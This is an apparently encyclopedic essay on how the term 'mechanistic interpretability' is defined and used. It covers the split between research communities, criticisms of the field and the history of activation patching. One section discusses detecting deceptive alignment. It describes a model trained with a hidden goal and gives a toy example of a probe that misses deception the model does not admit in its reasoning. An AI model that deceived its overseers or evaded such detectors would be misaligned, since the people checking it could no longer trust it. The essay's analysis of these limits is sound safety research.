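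The first half of this is well supported. The 2021 and 2022 definitions mention reverse engineering, and the DeepMind team's definition, which the author quotes as evidence of the new meaning, doesn't require it. The second half is oversimplified. Gao defines ambitious mechanistic interpretability as aiming "to fully understand how neural networks work". Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 small, one of the author's two examples of the old meaning, explains how the model handles one kind of sentence. It fits the old definition, but it is ambitious in Gao's sense only as a step towards that much larger goal.

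One commenter asked whether people really use "mechanistic interpretability" for probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and called that usage "perverse". The commenter would keep the term for studies of how a trained network computes something, such as the work on curve detectors, and use plain "interpretability" for looking at weights and activations in general. "Ambitious mechanistic interpretability" would then mean understanding every step from input to output, a requirement that excludes even the work on induction heads.

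Someone answered "Yep" and linked to the posters from the 2026 ICML workshop, but didn't sort them or say how many involve probes. A large set of posters would very likely include some probing papers under any of these definitions, since researchers use probes to find candidates for causal experiments. Supporting the claim about breadth would require a count of the papers that use probes without following up with causal experiments.

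A smaller list, from NEMI (2025), gives a rough idea. It gives the titles of the work accepted for NEMI's second workshop in random order, so the first few are a fair sample of that poster session. Two of the first six titles name a component or mechanism that carries out a computation. One is on "filter heads" in language models, and the other is on the attention mechanism behind the arrangement of objects in generated images. Two more are about representations, one on the geometry of word embeddings and one on a way to disentangle activations. The last two, on detecting planning and on whether an image generator "knows" what it is writing, name a behaviour or ability without indicating the method.

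Together with the 2024 prizes, these six titles show that studies of representations were a normal part of the workshops. This supports the claim that people use the phrase in a broad technical sense. Six titles are too few to establish what percentage of papers study representations, and a paper about geometry may also include interventions. The evidence doesn't show that most of the field has abandoned mechanisms, or that the mix changed between 2024 and 2026.

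### Can it detect deception?

People who cite older work on AI safety can easily misread the term. An example from LessWrong is a sentence like "mech interp would allow us to detect deceptive alignment", where deceptive alignment means that a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Someone who wrote this before 2023 probably meant reverse engineering, but a reader today may think of a probe.

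The idea is older than the phrase's first known appearance in print. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 summary by fellow safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes Olah's hope that developers could inspect a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned something dangerous. Hubinger adds that this works as long as the AI isn't trying to deceive the inspection tools.

Nanda went further in a 2022 list of ways interpretability might reduce the dangers of AI, suggesting that researchers might detect deception without understanding a whole model, by looking at random parts of it and identifying circuits or features. The list's title refers only to "interpretability", but circuits and features are terms from Olah's programme. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), the critic Charbel-Raphaël Segerie objects that deception may be spread so widely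 through a model that no particular part of it is deceptive. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie adds that other methods would probably work better for most purposes, particularly for countering deception.

Nanda's suggestion remains a hope if "mechanistic interpretability" is meant in its original sense. Researchers would have to find the circuits that produce deception in a capable model and explain how they work. The DeepMind team, which includes Nanda, writes that near-complete reverse engineering is still "far out of reach". Nanda had suggested that much less might be enough, but even a partial method has to find the part of the model that produces deception, and Segerie objects that there may be no such part.

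In the broad technical sense, the claim is already partly true. The DeepMind team describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and sparse autoencoders helped other researchers, who didn't know the goal, discover it. This evidence is limited because the investigators could also search the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. The team calls some of the solutions little more than "a fancy semantic search" and doubts that the same approach would work on a real case.

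The two-unit network shows why success in the broad sense doesn't guarantee success in the narrow one. Suppose x1 is 1 when the model is deceiving its user, x2 is 1 when it admits this in its written reasoning, and the output y is the deceptive act. If the training examples include only honest cases, (0,0), and admitted deception, (1,1), a probe on h2 detects deception perfectly on them.

Now the model deceives the user without admitting it, so the input is (1,0). The output is 3, but h2 is 0 and the probe detects nothing wrong. A researcher who had worked out the circuit would have known to watch h1, because the output doesn't depend on h2. The DeepMind team describes the same danger in a real detector. One that only recognises thoughts like "I should lie now" would score very well on a test but miss strategic deception.

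A company that says it has checked a model for deception with mechanistic interpretability might therefore mean that it understands how the model decides what to tell people, or that a probe trained on known examples of lying found nothing. These claims justify very different levels of trust, and readers can't tell from the phrase which one is meant. They could if the company named the method and the cases on which developers tested it.

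### A criticism that depends on the definition

Critics face the same problem. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has failed, with "roughly nonexistent" returns after more than a decade of effort. They describe its aim as reverse engineering AI systems by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for particular tasks. They support their verdict with five examples of disappointing research and recommend representation engineering instead.

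Some of their examples fall outside the field they define. The table compares them and their alternative with the original meaning and the broad technical sense.

| Example | Original meaning: reverse engineering | Broad technical sense |
|---|---|---|
| Images that activate a neuron strongly | As a step | Yes |
| Saliency maps | No | No |
| Finding what a neuron in BERT responds to | As a step | Yes |
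| A circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | As a step | Yes |
| Representation engineering, their alternative | No | Yes |

The saliency maps fit the term least well. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the finding that some maps barely change when researchers randomise a model's layers. Failures like this led Olah to look for another name. They count against mechanistic interpretability only in the term's broad cultural sense, which covers all interpretability research, but that sense also includes representation engineering.

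The Chinchilla example is the strongest evidence against reverse engineering. DeepMind researchers needed months of intensive work to find components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. This is one study from 2023, but it tests, on a large model, the method Hendrycks and Hiscott say they are criticising.

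They also argue, without relying on any particular experiment, that if an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind captured everything an advanced model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Simplifying also discards unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

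This argument is persuasive against seeking a short and complete explanation of a whole model. It is much weaker against studying a circuit for one kind of sentence, which deliberately leaves most of the model unexplained, and it has almost no force against probes. It also doesn't rule out a long explanation that people use software to search. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore have a good case against ambitious mechanistic interpretability in Gao's sense, but they apply it to a much larger field.

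In the broad technical sense of the phrase, Hendrycks and Hiscott's own article contradicts their claim that there have been almost no returns. They report that representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns in a model's activations, has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. Anyone who uses "mechanistic interpretability" for all work on internals would count this as an example. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gives further counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. One is that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a family of language models that compete with transformers. Because that discovery came from research into mechanisms, it counts against the claim even in the narrow technical sense, though it improved the models' capabilities and not their safety.

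The ambiguity even affects how the two authors describe the same event in two versions of their article. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were deprioritising work on sparse autoencoders, "their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". In the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The website version matches the team's own explanation that it cut back on one technique because the results didn't justify so much of the field's effort. Someone who read only the newsletter would conclude that one of the largest groups in the field had given up on the whole subject.

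## Does the label mark a community rather than a method?

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the many meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" to the history of the people who used the term. They say two groups of researchers came to study language models in similar ways with little contact between them, and "mechanistic" became a name for one of the groups.

This is not a claim that the phrase is empty. Two of Saphra and Wiegreffe's four senses are technical, they trace the word to causal mechanisms, and they write that most explicit definitions still rely on that meaning. Their point is that the technical definitions can't explain who gets the label, because computational linguists did research that fits them and often went without it. The argument has five steps:

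1. In computer vision, the phrase marked a real difference in method, because most other interpretability research there produced saliency maps.
2. In 2021 the researchers who studied circuits moved from images to language models.
3. Computational linguists were already studying the insides of language models, with similar aims and methods.
4. What still set the newcomers apart was their background, where they shared their work, and their concern that AI could threaten human existence. The label therefore came to identify authors.
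5. Computational linguists later adopted the label themselves, because it brought attention and resources.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the narrow cultural sense to the separation of the two groups and the broad one to the later adoption. They call the resulting confusion a "historical accident".

### A real difference in computer vision

Around 2020, research at machine learning conferences focused far more on images than on text. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any computational linguistics conference. Researchers who wanted to explain an image classifier usually made a saliency map. Tracing how weights combine simpler detectors into a curve detector was clearly a different method, no matter who did it.

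Researchers had looked inside image classifiers before Olah's team did. Barez and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what a classifier's filters had learned, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Olah's team added an account of how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Their work still contrasted clearly with the usual practice of the time, which is all that Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument requires.

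### The researchers who were already studying language

Researchers began examining the internals of neural networks that process language decades before transformers. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman used a statistical method for compressing data to follow the internal state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. In 2015 and 2016, two teams inspected neurons in recurrent networks, which process text in sequence and were the standard design before transformers. Barez and colleagues report that these teams found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation.

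Saphra and Wiegreffe date the start of a distinct field to 2016, when computational linguists began publishing focused studies of the grammar that networks had learned. Much of this work used probes to test, for instance, whether a layer's activations contained the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. Many of these researchers had trouble finding an audience at first. In November 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

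Transformers sped up this growth because they soon led the rankings on most language tasks, and many people wanted to know how they worked. So many studies examined BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, that the subject became known as "BERTology". BlackboxNLP had been running for three years when Anthropic published its first report on transformer circuits in December 2021.

Computational linguists had also argued over what such studies could prove. Saphra and Wiegreffe match each of four lines of research with later work from the mechanistic community.

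| Earlier research on language | What critics pointed out | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words | Some properties of the vectors had no bearing on what a model did, and word frequency shaped the geometry heavily | Directions that stand for truth or sentiment, or that steer a model |
| Attention maps, which show the words a model attends to | Attention may not explain the prediction | Attention patterns of individual heads, more often backed by interventions |
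| Single neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax | One neuron can respond to several unrelated things | Circuits and sparse autoencoders |
| Probes | Results meant little without a proper baseline | Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, with the same need for causal checks |

In the earlier debate, researchers had already found a problem with probes. Some compared probes on trained word representations with probes on random ones, and many probing methods appeared to extract more information from the random ones. A flexible probe can learn the task on its own, so its accuracy may reveal little about the network. Researchers responded by using simpler probes and by measuring how complex a probe had to be to succeed. Anyone who reads features out of a model's activations today faces the same problem.

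Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that in language, unlike in vision, the newcomers' goals and methods were "a direct continuation of the existing field". The table supports this for what people studied and the difficulties they met, but doesn't cover how complete an explanation they wanted. Elhage and colleagues, for example, wanted a readable version of a transformer's whole computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves mention another advance: earlier studies described attention heads one at a time, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact.

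Other surveys describe the overlap more cautiously. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, write that the separate communities "sometimes used similar techniques". Bereska and Gavves distinguish the field by its ambition and its concern for safety, so for them the difference is partly technical and partly cultural. The two groups' methods overlapped heavily, but the newcomers had a more demanding goal.

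### What set the newcomers apart

Many of the newcomers came from outside computational linguistics, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They had joined because of arguments that language models could endanger humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. They talked mostly on forums and in chat groups that few computational linguists read.

Each side could misunderstand why the other was absent. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have thought computational linguists weren't interested, when many simply didn't know the forums existed. Popular beginners' guides widened the gap because their reading lists on language models often started in 2021 or 2022, so a student could learn the subject without encountering the previous five years of research. When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, some computational linguists complained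 publicly that their papers ignored earlier work.

The groups also had different interests. Computational linguists drew on linguistics and on automata theory, the mathematical study of simple abstract machines. The mechanistic community was more interested in circuits and in how abilities emerge during training, and it tended to follow Anthropic's lead. After the company reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many similar papers quickly followed. But Saphra and Wiegreffe cite computational linguists who also studied training and had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018. The groups differed in how often they chose each topic, so a reader couldn't tell from a paper's topic which group had produced it.

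### Nanda's guide to the field

Saphra and Wiegreffe's main evidence from inside the community is Neel Nanda's 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. They write that Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and instead said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and ideas about evidence.

Nanda did write this, in a section comparing mechanistic interpretability with the rest of the field. He described a young subject still working out its boundaries, and warned readers that he was biased. But the guide's first entry defines the term technically, as reverse engineering networks from their learned weights down to algorithms that people can interpret. In the section on the wider field, Nanda also separates methods that treat a model as a black box from those that look inside, and says that mechanistic studies more often examine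 one model on one task in great detail. He calls this last description "fuzzy and far from universal".

Nanda therefore had a definition, and appealed to culture only when he tried to separate his field from other research on model internals. One item on his list, the kinds of evidence people care about, concerns method as much as culture. Saphra and Wiegreffe's summary makes the passage sound more purely social than it is. The passage still supports their case, because one of the field's leading teachers couldn't define its boundary by technique alone.

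They also call the guide inconsistent. Nanda lists activation patching as a mechanistic technique and credits it to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, though Vig and colleagues had already used it in 2020. But he lists ROME, the method the 2022 paper is best known for, as non-mechanistic.

The paper has two parts. First, Meng and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", restored individual activations to their original values, and checked which ones brought back the right answer. Then they edited the model's weights so that its answers placed the tower in Rome, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. This editing method is called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing.

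Nanda lists the search for the fact, under the name "causal tracing", among the mechanistic techniques, and the editing among the non-mechanistic ones. This reasonably separates finding out how a model works from changing what it does. The same four people did both, so the division can't depend on who did the work. One of them, Belinkov, helped found BlackboxNLP, so Nanda was crediting a central technique of his own field partly to a leading member of the other community.

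The guide contains a better example for Saphra and Wiegreffe's case. Nanda counts "max activating dataset examples" as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher runs many inputs through a model and looks for a pattern in those that activate a neuron most strongly. The result is a correlation, which Nanda calls weak evidence. Probing is also correlational, but Nanda lists it as non-mechanistic.

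Neither technique reverse engineers anything, so Nanda's definition doesn't explain why they are on different lists. Their origins might, because Olah's team used the first technique heavily and probes came from computational linguistics. The reason might also be technical, since a probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance, while the strongest examples can suggest one that nobody had thought of. Nanda says only that the techniques on the second list are less central and that he knows them less well.

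### "We are all mechanistic now"

By 2024, people outside the original community were using the phrase for their own research. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many computational linguists adopted it to show that they were part of the conversation. They explain the appeal half in jest: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." In a footnote to the last reason, they cite a *Washington Post* article and say that student societies at many elite universities discuss AI risk over meals.

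The motive is plausible, since the community had grants, training programmes and eager students, but Saphra and Wiegreffe offer little evidence that anyone acted on it. Their only source for the claim about signalling is a post by Nanda, who wrote that he was glad "a bunch of people" with no apparent connection to effective altruism now used the term. Nanda doesn't say that these people were computational linguists or why they had adopted the term, and nobody surveyed or interviewed them to find out.

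Other explanations fit the same facts. A computational linguist who patched activations in 2024 was doing mechanistic interpretability by its strictest common definition, and may have used the phrase because it was accurate. Someone who trained probes could justify the phrase by its broad technical sense. Authors also tend to use the words their readers will search for. Any of these reasons could have operated alongside money and students, so the claim that money and students drew researchers to the label is the least secure step in the argument.

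Saphra and Wiegreffe think the spread of the label could do harm. They compare it with other disputed words in interpretability, such as "feature", which can mean a direction inside a model or a property of its input data. Researchers usually settle such disputes by debating them at the same conferences and in the same journals, but computational linguists adopted "mechanistic" without that kind of exchange. A shared name can then make the field look united while two groups keep duplicating each other's research.

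### Sorting papers by their authors

Others besides Saphra and Wiegreffe suspected that the label marked a community more than a method. In 2024 Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, posted that he still didn't fully understand the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic interpretability. He wrote that it seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network?" Another person asked whether the phrase was "a sexier way of saying interpretability".

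Andreas had worked on both sides, so he was well placed to notice a technical difference. In 2020 he co-wrote a study of neurons that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite in their account of earlier research, and in 2023 he and Max Tegmark, a co-organiser of the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, co-wrote a paper with "mechanistic explanation" in its title. That he couldn't name the difference is good evidence that it was unclear, but weaker evidence that it was social, which he offered only as a guess with a question mark.

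A stronger test would need a way to tell who belongs to which community. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by the lead authors' backgrounds and connections, which partly assumes the conclusion. If a paper counts as "mechanistic interpretability" only when its lead authors came through the mechanistic community, such papers will come from that community whatever methods they use.

The sorting has some use because it could have shown that the label matched a method, for example if one group had only trained probes and the other had only traced circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead found that the groups had methods in common. But that finding concerns what the groups did. To settle whether people apply the phrase according to community, someone would have to count how they use it.

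Suppose a researcher collected 200 papers from 2023 that patch activations in language models, 100 by the newcomers and 100 by computational linguists. If 80 of the newcomers' papers used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and only 20 of the computational linguists' did, authorship would predict the label even though the method was the same. If 50 in each group used it, authorship would not predict the label. The researcher could then compare patching papers with probing papers within one community to see whether the method made a difference. These numbers are invented, and Saphra and Wiegreffe give no real ones. They rely on citations, history and social media posts, and they admit that the events central to their history are barely two years old.

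A fair test of whether the label marks a community needs papers from 2022 or later. The two studies of GPT-2 small share a basic method, and only the one from the mechanistic community uses the label, but Vig and colleagues published theirs in 2020, before the phrase's first known appearance in print, so they could hardly have used it.

A footnote in *Mechanistic?* contains some evidence against the narrow cultural sense. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that authors in the mechanistic community don't always call their own work mechanistic interpretability, and may have stricter definitions of the term. For those authors, at least, the label must depend on something besides membership in the community.

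Saphra and Wiegreffe presented the paper at BlackboxNLP in November 2024. Their slides include a request for a show of hands on who identifies with the NLP interpretability community and who with the mechanistic one, but don't record the count. In the slides, they define the mechanistic community as researchers who identify themselves as doing mechanistic interpretability, whereas the paper's definition is based on lead authors' background. A computational linguist who starts to use the label therefore joins the community under the slides' definition but not under the paper's. Saphra and Wiegreffe present the change as a step toward the broad cultural sense, in which the phrase covers everyone.

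### Replies and later definitions

Neither Olah nor Nanda seems to have published a rebuttal. Saphra and Wiegreffe thank both for discussing the paper and giving feedback, but that doesn't mean Olah and Nanda agree with it.

Remarks by Olah and Nanda support parts of the history. In one of the 2024 posts about the origin of the phrase, Olah added that it had since become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". He thus acknowledged that the meaning had broadened, but he didn't mention a community. At the BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, Nanda conceded that his colleagues' efforts to publish at academic conferences hadn't reached the specialised venues for language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the ACL's rules on posting papers online before review had also discouraged people until the association changed them in 2024.

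Several later authors cite *Mechanistic?* but still define the phrase by its content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can see the definition of a science as "a grab-bag of associations", but prefer a definition based on the field's goal. Their four conditions for an explanation don't mention who produced it. They are proposing how people should use the phrase, which doesn't refute Saphra and Wiegreffe's description of how people do use it.

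*Unboxing the Black Box* repeats the story of the two communities but wrongly cites Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that both are united by the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that concern about catastrophic risk was one of the main things that set the newcomers apart. They think both groups are motivated by curiosity, social responsibility and the wish to build better tools.

The same survey includes the 2020 causal mediation study of GPT-2 in a table of milestones in mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues count Elman's work from 1991 as part of the field's history. By 2025, then, some researchers were applying the label to work based on what it did, even when its authors had no tie to the community that made the phrase popular.

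### Have the two communities merged?

The clearest sign of merging comes from BlackboxNLP, the computational linguists' own workshop. In 2025 it ran a competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes as a comparison of mechanistic interpretability techniques.

The competition used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. It covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other compares methods, including sparse autoencoders, for extracting meaningful variables from a model's activations. In both parts, a method does well if it recovers the relevant causes precisely and concisely.

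Belinkov and Wiegreffe are among the benchmark's authors, as is Iván Arcuschin, who helped run the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. People from both communities in Saphra and Wiegreffe's history therefore used the label together, and they tied it to a causal standard close to the narrow technical sense. If the phrase had spread only as a sign of community membership, there would be no reason for that standard to spread with it.

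The 2026 survey suggests the same. Barez wrote it with colleagues including Saphra, Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both Sajjad and Elazar for research in the older tradition. The survey's technical criteria apply to a method regardless of who uses it.

Shared author lists don't show that ordinary members of the two communities have mixed. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe told an audience at the BlackboxNLP workshop that members of the mechanistic community rarely came to the workshop or to computational linguistics conferences, despite invitations. There seem to be no later attendance figures. *Unboxing the Black Box* adds that many researchers whose work would count as mechanistic interpretability may not know the term, so some academics probably still do it under other names.

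The original community also remains recognisable even as its methods change. In 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he had listed as non-mechanistic three years earlier. His team at Google DeepMind now picks projects by asking whether they suit the skills of interpretability researchers, which *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* calls "a much broader question" than whether a project counts as interpretability.

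Nanda's team now defines the term by the use of weights and activations and the aim of explaining behaviour, so the definition covers a computational linguist's probe from 2017 as readily as one of Nanda's own. This is a reason not to read his change of mind as support for the cultural account, in which probes became mechanistic once the right people used them. The team also declines to use the phrase for studies that only read a model's written reasoning, even though its own members carry them out. If the label simply followed the community, it would apply to those studies too.

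Saphra and Wiegreffe's account fits the years from about 2022 to 2024 better than the present. In those years the two groups had little contact, insiders struggled to define the boundary, and at least one researcher who knew both groups couldn't see a technical difference. Even for that period, the evidence shows that the label carried information about authors but doesn't rule out that it carried other information too. Since 2025, people from both groups have used the label for the same kinds of work.

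Saphra and Wiegreffe also wrote that the AI safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking some money and people with it, and that others would probably carry on out of curiosity. In 2025 and 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from the original goal of understanding networks completely, but both kept working on interpretability for the sake of safety.

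## Is it a new name for older causal analysis?

The overlap between the two communities has led to a sharper complaint that the newcomers renamed work others had already done. According to *Why mechanistic?*, a short 2025 blog post, people rebranded language model interpretability as "mechanistic" although "similar lines of work were already going on under a different name".

According to the full case against the newcomers, computational linguists were changing a language model's activations and measuring the effect on its output by April 2020, which is enough to meet the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic interpretability". Researchers who took up language models from 2021 onwards used the same technique for some of their best-known results. They taught it to beginners as part of a new field, and Nanda's popular guide credited it to a 2022 paper. The new name then attracted students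 and grants. If all this is right, "mechanistic interpretability" is a new name for an existing kind of causal analysis, and its adoption deprived the people who had developed that analysis of credit.

Activation patching is the best test case for this question because it fits the causal definition and its history is easy to trace from paper to paper.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues took causal mediation analysis from statistics, where it dates to at least 1992. In their introductory example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head as a mediator between a sentence and the model's prediction.

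They measured bias by dividing the probability of the word that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the word that fits it. For "The nurse said that", this is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", which is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect of the change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The indirect effect is the part that passes through one mediator:

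indirect effect = average over u of [ y(u, z ← z′) / y(u) − 1 ].

Here u is the original sentence and y(u) is its ratio. The mediator is z, and z′ is the value it would have if "man" replaced "nurse". The indirect effect is the proportional change in the ratio when z is set to z′ and the sentence stays the same. If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, meaning the ratio had doubled. For the direct effect, the sentence changes and z keeps its original value.

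Medical researchers can't observe the same patient with and without a drug, so they have to estimate one of the two outcomes. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers studying a neural network don't have this problem, because they can run the same sentence through it under any intervention they like.

The experiments on neurons used 169 professions in 17 sentence templates, for 2,873 examples. In GPT-2 small, changing about 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings, where the model first turns words into numbers, or in the first layer after them. The neurons also worked together, since the average effects of changing them one at a time added up to only 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. In a copy of the model with random weights, the total effect was 0.12, so the bias came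 from training.

Researchers had intervened on a language model's internals before. Vig and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust the internal state of an older type of network as it processed a sentence. The new part, according to Vig and colleagues, was applying mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects, to deep language models.

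### Checking BERT against an algorithm

In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They asked whether BERT had learned a particular algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another. For example, if children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference goes the other way, from flowers to plants. The algorithm finds the relation between the two words, here "plants" and "flowers", and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

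They built a set of 2,678 sentence pairs like these and trained BERT further until it handled the negated ones well. They then looked for where the model stored the relation between the two words. Probes did little to narrow the search, because they recovered the relation accurately at 34 of the 36 locations tested.

The team therefore ran BERT on one sentence pair while replacing its activations at one location with those from another pair. They made the same swap in the algorithm and compared the answers. At the most promising location, they did this for every combination of examples, about seven million swaps. BERT matched the algorithm on every swap within four groups of examples, the largest containing 98. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of matching groups with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth.

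The largest group was still less than 4 percent of the data, which is why the title includes the word "partially". Geiger and colleagues point out that they searched only one location exhaustively and may have missed larger groups.

This work is closer than the gender study to the December 2021 definition of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. Twenty months before that definition appeared, Geiger and colleagues used interventions to investigate which algorithm a transformer carries out. But they started with an algorithm they had written themselves, whereas reverse engineering aims to discover one that nobody has written down.

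### Facts in GPT-2 XL

The paper that Nanda's guide credits is a study of where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used noise to make GPT-2 XL less likely to complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" correctly, then restored one activation at a time. Their formula is

indirect effect = P(answer with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer with noise).

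Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Restoring the output of one module recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

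Meng and colleagues named the technique causal tracing, but they wrote that they were using causal mediation analysis and credited Vig and colleagues with showing that it suits this kind of problem. Belinkov co-wrote both papers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), which applies causal tracing to a two-layer model, describes it as "essentially causal mediation analysis applied to the internal states of transformer models".

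### One operation with several names

All three teams ran a model on one input, replaced some of its activations with values from another run, and let the rest of the computation continue. Later that year, Wang and colleagues used the same method to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name. The studies used the method for different purposes.

| Study | Purpose | What they replaced | Source of the new value | What they measured |
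|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Find the parts that carry gender bias | Neurons and attention weights | A sentence with one word changed | Ratio of two probabilities |
| Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Test whether BERT follows a given algorithm | All activations at one token and layer | Another example from the data | Agreement with the algorithm |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Locate facts in order to edit them | Activations at one token and layer, or one module's output | The same sentence without noise | Change in the right answer's probability |
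| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Explain how the model picks a name | Outputs of attention heads | Sentences about unrelated people | Preference for the right name |

The models did not get bigger. The largest model in the 2020 gender study was GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues later used the smallest standard version of GPT-2. Their study was the first of these four to place itself in mechanistic interpretability. Nanda then listed patching among the field's techniques and published a faster approximation of it in 2023, and a tutorial followed in 2024.

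Two of the technique's new names came from the older community or from people working with it. Geiger and colleagues presented the interchange intervention at BlackboxNLP, the computational linguists' workshop, and a founder of that workshop co-wrote the paper on causal tracing. Machine learning researchers often invent names for variants of existing methods, and here both communities did so.

Wang and colleagues did add a technique they called path patching. A small example shows why it is useful. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, h1 = x and h2 = h1, with output y = 3·h2. When x is 0, patching either hidden unit to 1 raises y to 3. The same thing happens in a different network where h1 = x, h2 = x and y is three times the larger of h1 and h2. Patching one unit at a time therefore can't show whether h1 works through h2 or separately from it.

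To find out, the researcher patches h1 while holding h2 at 0. In the first network, y stays at 0 because h1 affects y only through h2. In the second, y rises to 3. Path patching applies this idea to attention heads and can show which head passes information to which.

Statisticians already called such quantities path-specific effects. Vig and colleagues recommended them as a next step to identify "the exact mechanisms through which biases arise", and Meng and colleagues used a version of them to isolate the feed-forward modules.

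### What the public complaints were about

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote social media posts from 2023 and 2024 in which researchers complain that newer work ignores or repeats older work. The quoted text doesn't mention activation patching or causal analysis.

Only Belinkov's complaint has a certain target, the paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others that introduced representation engineering. In 2023 Belinkov praised the paper as important but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". The complaint had a real basis. According to the forum post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, training a linear classifier on activations is an extremely well-known technique, and in the paper's own comparison it reads concepts about as well as the new methods, though the post describes this single experiment as weak evidence. But representation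 engineering is a poor example of mechanistic interpretability taking over older work, because its inventors offered it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

Shauli Ravfogel, also in 2023, objected that many of the claims in an unnamed "post" "were published in the past", except for "the autoencoder bit", which Ravfogel thought was probably unnecessary for many of the findings. The post was most likely *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer and was published on Anthropic's website. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't confirm this. If it was, Ravfogel was criticizing a central work of the mechanistic community, but the complaint concerned findings about features, not a causal method.

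Yoav Artzi made a milder complaint, comparing a new result to distributional semantics, which studies a word's meaning through the words that appear around it. Artzi recalled an example about Florida from a 2014 paper and granted that current models probably do much better, but thought that "the ability is likely not new". The new result may be from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), though this is again a guess based on the wording. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the Llama-2 models represent the locations of places and the dates of events as directions in their activations. They took this as evidence that such models learn a coherent model of the world and not only superficial statistics.

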